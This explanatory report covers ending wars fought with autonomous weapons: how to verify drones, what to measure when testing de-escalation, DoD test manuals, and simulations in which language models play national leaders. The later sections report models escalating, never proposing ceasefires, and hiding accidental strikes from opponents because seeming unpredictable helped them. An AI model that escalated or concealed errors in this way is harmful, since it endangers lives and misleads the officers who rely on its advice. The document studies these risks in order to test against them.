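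Software is also hard to verify. An inspector who examined a drone on Monday could not be sure that it was running the same program on Tuesday, because an update may take only minutes. The drone's location is easier to verify. Kemp suggests surrounding withdrawn weapons with sensors that detect any movement in or out of the storage area. Monitors could lock South's remaining 19 drones in one shed and North's 20 in another without knowing anything about their software. This doesn't work for air defences, which have to stay in place and switched on.

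Governments can use drones to take part in a war without admitting it. Small Wars Journal (2026) argues that middle powers can now fight directly in several conflicts at once at low cost and with no risk to their own personnel. If a third state had been flying drones for South from a distant base, it might not sign the ceasefire, and its drones would not appear on any register. Mediators would have to persuade it privately to stop, or get South to accept responsibility for every drone launched from South's territory.

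Armed groups are harder to include. Estrada Bata and Morais Figueiredo (2026), in *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups*, attribute the rapid spread of drones among such groups in Myanmar to commercial parts, freely available instructions and networks that share know-how. A group that builds its own drones has no reason to program them with coordinates from an agreement it did not sign, and it may want the ceasefire to fail.

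North and South can plan for this by agreeing that after an attack from an unknown source, they will talk by telephone and make a joint visit, and that neither will treat it as an attack by the other until they have done both. The investigation could be slow, and South might be secretly helping the group, but North could still shoot down whatever crossed the border in the meantime.

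## Testing whether a system de-escalates

North and South could agree on every value in their schedule and still discover at 18:00 that one of their weapons keeps firing. To find this out earlier, testers would stage the end of a war, in simulation or on a firing range, and record what the weapon's software does after it should have stopped.

### What a test would measure

Four measurements would cover most of what matters on the border.

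- **Time from the ceasefire to the last shot.** The clock starts at 18:00 and stops at the last shot that a weapon fires without an officer's approval. Testers should report the slowest weapon as well as the average. If 19 of South's drones stop at once and one goes on searching for 20 minutes, the average is only one minute, although the twentieth drone could restart the war.
- **Shots at an opponent who has stopped.** Testers control the simulated opponent, so they know when it has really stopped, even if no message has reached the weapon. They can therefore count mistaken shots during an unannounced pause too.
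- **Failures to answer a real attack.** For the air defences, this means an incoming weapon that they do not try to intercept. For a battery that needs an officer's approval, it means an alert that comes too late or not at all.
- **Early returns of permission.** Testers count how often the software regains permission to fire without the evidence or approval that its recovery rule requires. Oktenli's slow-recovery rule is meant to prevent this failure.

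Testers should report these results together, because a weapon that is switched off would score perfectly on every measure except how often it fails to respond to an attack.

### Why recognition accuracy is not enough

Developers often describe recognition software by its accuracy, the share of objects it classifies correctly. A ceasefire doesn't affect this figure, so software that was 99% accurate just before a ceasefire will still be 99% accurate just after it.

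Suppose North tests three configurations of its weapons, all with the same recognition software. Over many runs after the ceasefire, the test presents 100 of South's vehicles driving away and 100 of its drones attacking. The weapons fire at every target they recognise and have permission to attack.

| Configuration after 18:00 | Recognition accuracy | Withdrawing vehicles fired at | Attacking drones fired at |
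|---|---|---|---|
| Wartime rules still on | 99% | 99 | 99 |
| Everything switched off | 99% | 0 | 0 |
| Battery locked, air defences on | 99% | 0 | 99 |

All three configurations are equally accurate, but only the last does what North wants. With the wartime rules still on, better recognition would lead to more shots at departing vehicles. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, says more generally that technical measures of a system may not correspond directly to its performance in operations (CNAS, 2025). It recommends that developers, testers and operators start discussing the measurements early and keep revising them.

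Accuracy still matters during a ceasefire, since a false missile label like the one in the Tornado case could still trigger automated self-defence.

### Three versions of the border ceasefire

A test of North's weapons could use three scenarios with the same opening, so that at 18:00 neither the software nor the operators could distinguish between them.

| Scenario | What South does | What North's weapons should do | What counts as a failure |
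|---|---|---|---|
| True ceasefire | Sends the notice, stops firing at 18:00 and withdraws its guns | Fire nothing across the border | Any automatic shot at South |
| Feigned ceasefire | Sends the same notice and goes quiet, then fires 50 shells and launches 19 drones at 18:30 | Intercept at once, and alert an officer who can unlock the battery | Late interception, a late alert, or a battery that unlocks itself |
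| Accidental violation | Keeps the ceasefire, but its late drone crosses at 18:10 | Destroy the drone, keep the battery locked, and return to the ordinary ceasefire state after an officer's review | Fire on the launch site, or a return to the war state |

Testers would then vary the details. They could jam the link just as the stop order goes out, set one radar's clock three minutes slow, or let the late drone hit the fuel truck. They could also turn a jammer off for five seconds to see whether a weapon regains permission to fire.

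The simulated South has to react to what North does. Testers won't have South's real software, so they would have to write several substitutes: one that fires back after every shell, one that fires back after half of them, one that never fires back and one that responds at random. The real software might still behave differently from all of these.

Real crews should take part, preferably without knowing that the exercise includes a ceasefire, because operators who expect one will probably be more careful than a crew at the end of a long shift.

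Rare failures take many runs to find. If a weapon fails in a share *p* of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below *p*, testers need enough clean runs to bring that chance down to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which means *n* ≈ 3 ÷ *p*

Ruling out a failure rate of 1% or more takes about 300 runs without a failure, and ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 or more takes about 3,000. No army could afford that many live flights, so most of the runs would have to be simulated, with enough real flights to check that the simulation is realistic.

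### What current test procedures require

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101*, in effect since December 2024, sets American procedures for the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Operational testing examines how a system performs in realistic conditions with the people who will use it. The manual does not yet apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, because the procedures for testing them are not mature. It would therefore not cover an AI adviser based on a language model or a battery that had learned its response rule through reinforcement learning.

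Several of the manual's requirements would be useful for a ceasefire test. Testers must evaluate how often a system performs its assigned tasks correctly, how often it performs unintended ones and how quickly it responds to its user. They also examine whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react to it. Some of the test data must stay hidden from the developers so they cannot tune the software to pass. Test organisations must also support monitoring of systems in service, including "automated alert or disengage systems" and ways to revert to a safer mode.

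If the user's input is a stop order, the response time is close to the time from the ceasefire to the last shot. Testers could also count a shot at a withdrawing column as an unintended task. But the manual's procedures do not mention ceasefires, escalation or the end of hostilities, so whoever plans the test for a particular weapon decides whether to apply the measures in this way. The Department of Defense suggests drawing the hidden data from existing scenarios, such as those for defence planning. If a planning scenario ends while the war is still going on, the test will end at that point too.

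The requirement for a safer mode applies when a system's performance becomes "problematic". Like the deactivation rule in Directive 3000.09, it may therefore not cover a weapon that is working properly after 18:00. The manual also has no specific procedure for testing how a weapon returns from a safer mode, when permission to fire might be restored too early.

Two Department of Defense guidebooks cover developmental testing, which takes place while engineers are still working on the design. This would be the cheapest time to discover that a weapon has no ceasefire state. *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) lists emergent behaviour, human-machine teaming and "calibrated trust" among the critical areas to test. Calibrated trust means that operators rely on a system only as far as its performance justifies. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) addresses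 the challenges of testing systems with little or no operator involvement.

Published tests of how autonomous weapons behave when hostilities end are hard to find. Armed forces may have run such tests in secret, and manufacturers presumably check that an order to hold fire works, but neither would help South's officers judge how quickly North's weapons will stop.

### Language models as national leaders

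The closest published experiments test language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers have asked these models to play national leaders in a crisis and recorded whether they escalate.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test. In each simulation, one model played eight countries for 14 simulated days, starting from a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) later reused this design to test whether simple changes could reduce escalation. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used a different game, in which two models play against each other as leaders of rival nuclear powers.

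| Study | Models | Runs | Actions on offer | De-escalating choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | GPT-4, GPT-4-Base, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama 2-Chat-70b | 10 for each model and starting situation | 27, from negotiations to nuclear attack | No model de-escalated over the course of a simulation |
| Elbaum and Panter | Mistral-7B | 10 for each of six set-ups | 27 | More frequent after the changes, though escalation continued |
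| Payne | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash | 21 games with 329 turns | 30, of which 8 were de-escalating | None of the 8; a return to pre-crisis positions in 6.9% of choices |

Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024), a policy brief on the first of these studies, reports that all five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict. GPT-4-Base, the only one without reinforcement learning from human feedback (training that rewards answers people prefer), escalated most. This suggests that training can affect escalation, but one model without this feedback is little evidence, and all five are now several generations old.

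Models also differ in how readily they escalate. Elbaum and Panter describe a separate benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, who tested seven models on 400 geopolitical scenarios. Llama 3.1 8B escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the models were most aggressive when they played the United States or the United Kingdom.

### What happened in Payne's nuclear crises

In each turn of Payne's game, two models moved at the same time. Each assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ran from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack on cities, and no model ever chose the option to cease military activities and propose a ceasefire.

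The models sometimes reduced the level of violence. In 45 of about 650 choices they ordered all their forces back to their pre-crisis positions, and at other times they moved to a less violent option. But they never made a concession, even when they were losing. The headline figure of 95% in King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) refers to threats of nuclear use rather than de-escalation, and Payne gives the same percentage for games in which at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon.

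Payne reports how models responded to pressure. A model's opponent de-escalated after 25% of 268 nuclear-level actions, which include threats. The share was lower after actual nuclear use, at 18% in the main text and 14% in an appendix. Payne doesn't report how often a model de-escalated after its opponent had done so, which would be the most useful figure for a ceasefire.

Individual games suggest that restraint lasted when both players were inclined to it, and that more aggressive opponents exploited it. GPT-5.2 was usually restrained in games without a deadline, and it lost all four that it played against other models, which often treated its restraint as an opportunity in their reasoning. In another game, Claude recognised that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for an attack, and it de-escalated. Gemini de-escalated in response, but Claude then gradually built up pressure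 and won. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a test of alliance credibility, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns.

The game also included accidents like South's late drone. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the program would replace it with a more extreme one. Only the model that had the accident knew it was unintended. Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. The instructions prompted the models to consider telling their opponents about an accident, but none ever told them. Some reasoned that the accident made them look usefully unpredictable, while their opponents took it as deliberate. On the border, an adviser with the same habits might discourage South's officer from phoning North about the drone.

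GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne cautions that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the stories that came with them, one of which warned of an imminent nuclear attack. The result is still a reason to test how AI advisers behave in the last hour before a ceasefire, because the start time is a deadline for any army that wants to take more territory.

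### How much the simulations show

The models in Payne's game may have proposed no ceasefires partly because the rules gave them little reason to. In each turn, the side that chose the more escalatory action usually gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. The players could not end a game by agreement. A model that stopped fighting while its opponent attacked would have lost ground, and if both had stopped, the game would have continued until the turn limit. Some instructions also included warnings that backing down would look weak or encourage other challengers.

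The sample is also small. None of the 21 games included a ceasefire proposal, but by the same calculation as for the weapon test, that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 13% of games, even if all the games were alike. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for robust statistical confidence in all the findings, and that newer models may behave differently.

Panda and Reddie (2026) make a broader criticism in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*. They argue that it is a "category error" to treat games between language models as a substitute for war games, which are meant to study how people make decisions under pressure. Games between models provide data about models, not about governments. Payne partly agrees, saying that simulations need to be calibrated against what is known about human reasoning.

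Panda and Reddie also suggest that the escalation comes from the published text that language models learn from. The best-known books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to end a war or accept a defeat. Governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, but discuss their doubts in private. This explanation is plausible, but Panda and Reddie do not test it, and they say that reasoning about how models weigh such influences is very uncertain.

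The main limitation of the simulations for autonomous weapons is that they tested language models that give advice, not a weapon's control software. The software that locks North's battery at 18:00 could be a short set of fixed rules that includes nothing about reputation or resolve. The simulations provide no evidence about whether such software would escalate or stop.

They are more relevant to the officer who can unlock the battery. Elbaum and Panter imagine a staff officer at US European Command who gives a model data on Russian troop movements and asks it for ways to deter an attack. North's duty officer might similarly ask a model at 18:14 whether to approve two shells and, with three minutes to decide, accept its answer. North could test the model on the same three border scenarios, counting how often it recommends firing after the late drone and how often it recommends calling South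 first.

### Comparisons with people

The models' behaviour would be easier to interpret if people had played the same games. Payne cites one such comparison, in which Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave language models and national security experts the same crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and the scenario's wording strongly affected their choices.

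For its report *Algorithmic Stability*, CSIS ran crisis simulations in which human players led nuclear-armed rivals and had different amounts of information about the other side's AI. These differences do not seem to have changed how far the players escalated. Like RAND's 2020 war game, the simulations tested how people behave when AI is involved, so they can't be used to judge whether an AI system would stand down.

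### Reducing escalation by changing the instructions

Elbaum and Panter tested two changes that need no technical skill. One was to lower the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are. The other was to add fewer than 50 words to its instructions of about 1,800 words. They scored every action, from −2 for steps such as opening peace negotiations to 60 for nuclear escalation, and averaged the scores.

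| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| A short summary of research on escalation | Less than 1 point lower | 8% |
| An instruction to balance objectives against the risk of unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| An instruction to think about ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

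Asking the model to think about de-escalation worked much better than giving it facts about escalation. It also eliminated nuclear actions, though there were only about six across the ten unmodified runs.

Elbaum and Panter's results are too narrow to establish their conclusion that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. They tested one small model from a neutral starting point, with ten runs for each change. They chose that model as a hard case because its developers had done little to train it to avoid harmful answers, but larger models might respond differently. Escalation also continued under every change. On the last day, the average escalation score was 6.5 with the de-escalation instruction and 11.1 without it.

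The score also does not penalize a model for failing to respond to a real attack. A model that recommended peace talks while 50 shells were landing on North would score very well. Elbaum and Panter acknowledge that their simulation cannot measure whether the countries achieved their other objectives. Testers would therefore have to run an adviser with the new instruction through the feigned ceasefire as well as the true one.

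Elbaum and Panter suggest further training on specialised material as a stronger remedy, but they did not try it. Payne suspects that training with human feedback explains GPT-5.2's restraint, though he cannot confirm this from outside OpenAI. If he is right, the model lost most of the restraint it had gained from training when a deadline approached, so testers should also check any retrained adviser under time pressure.
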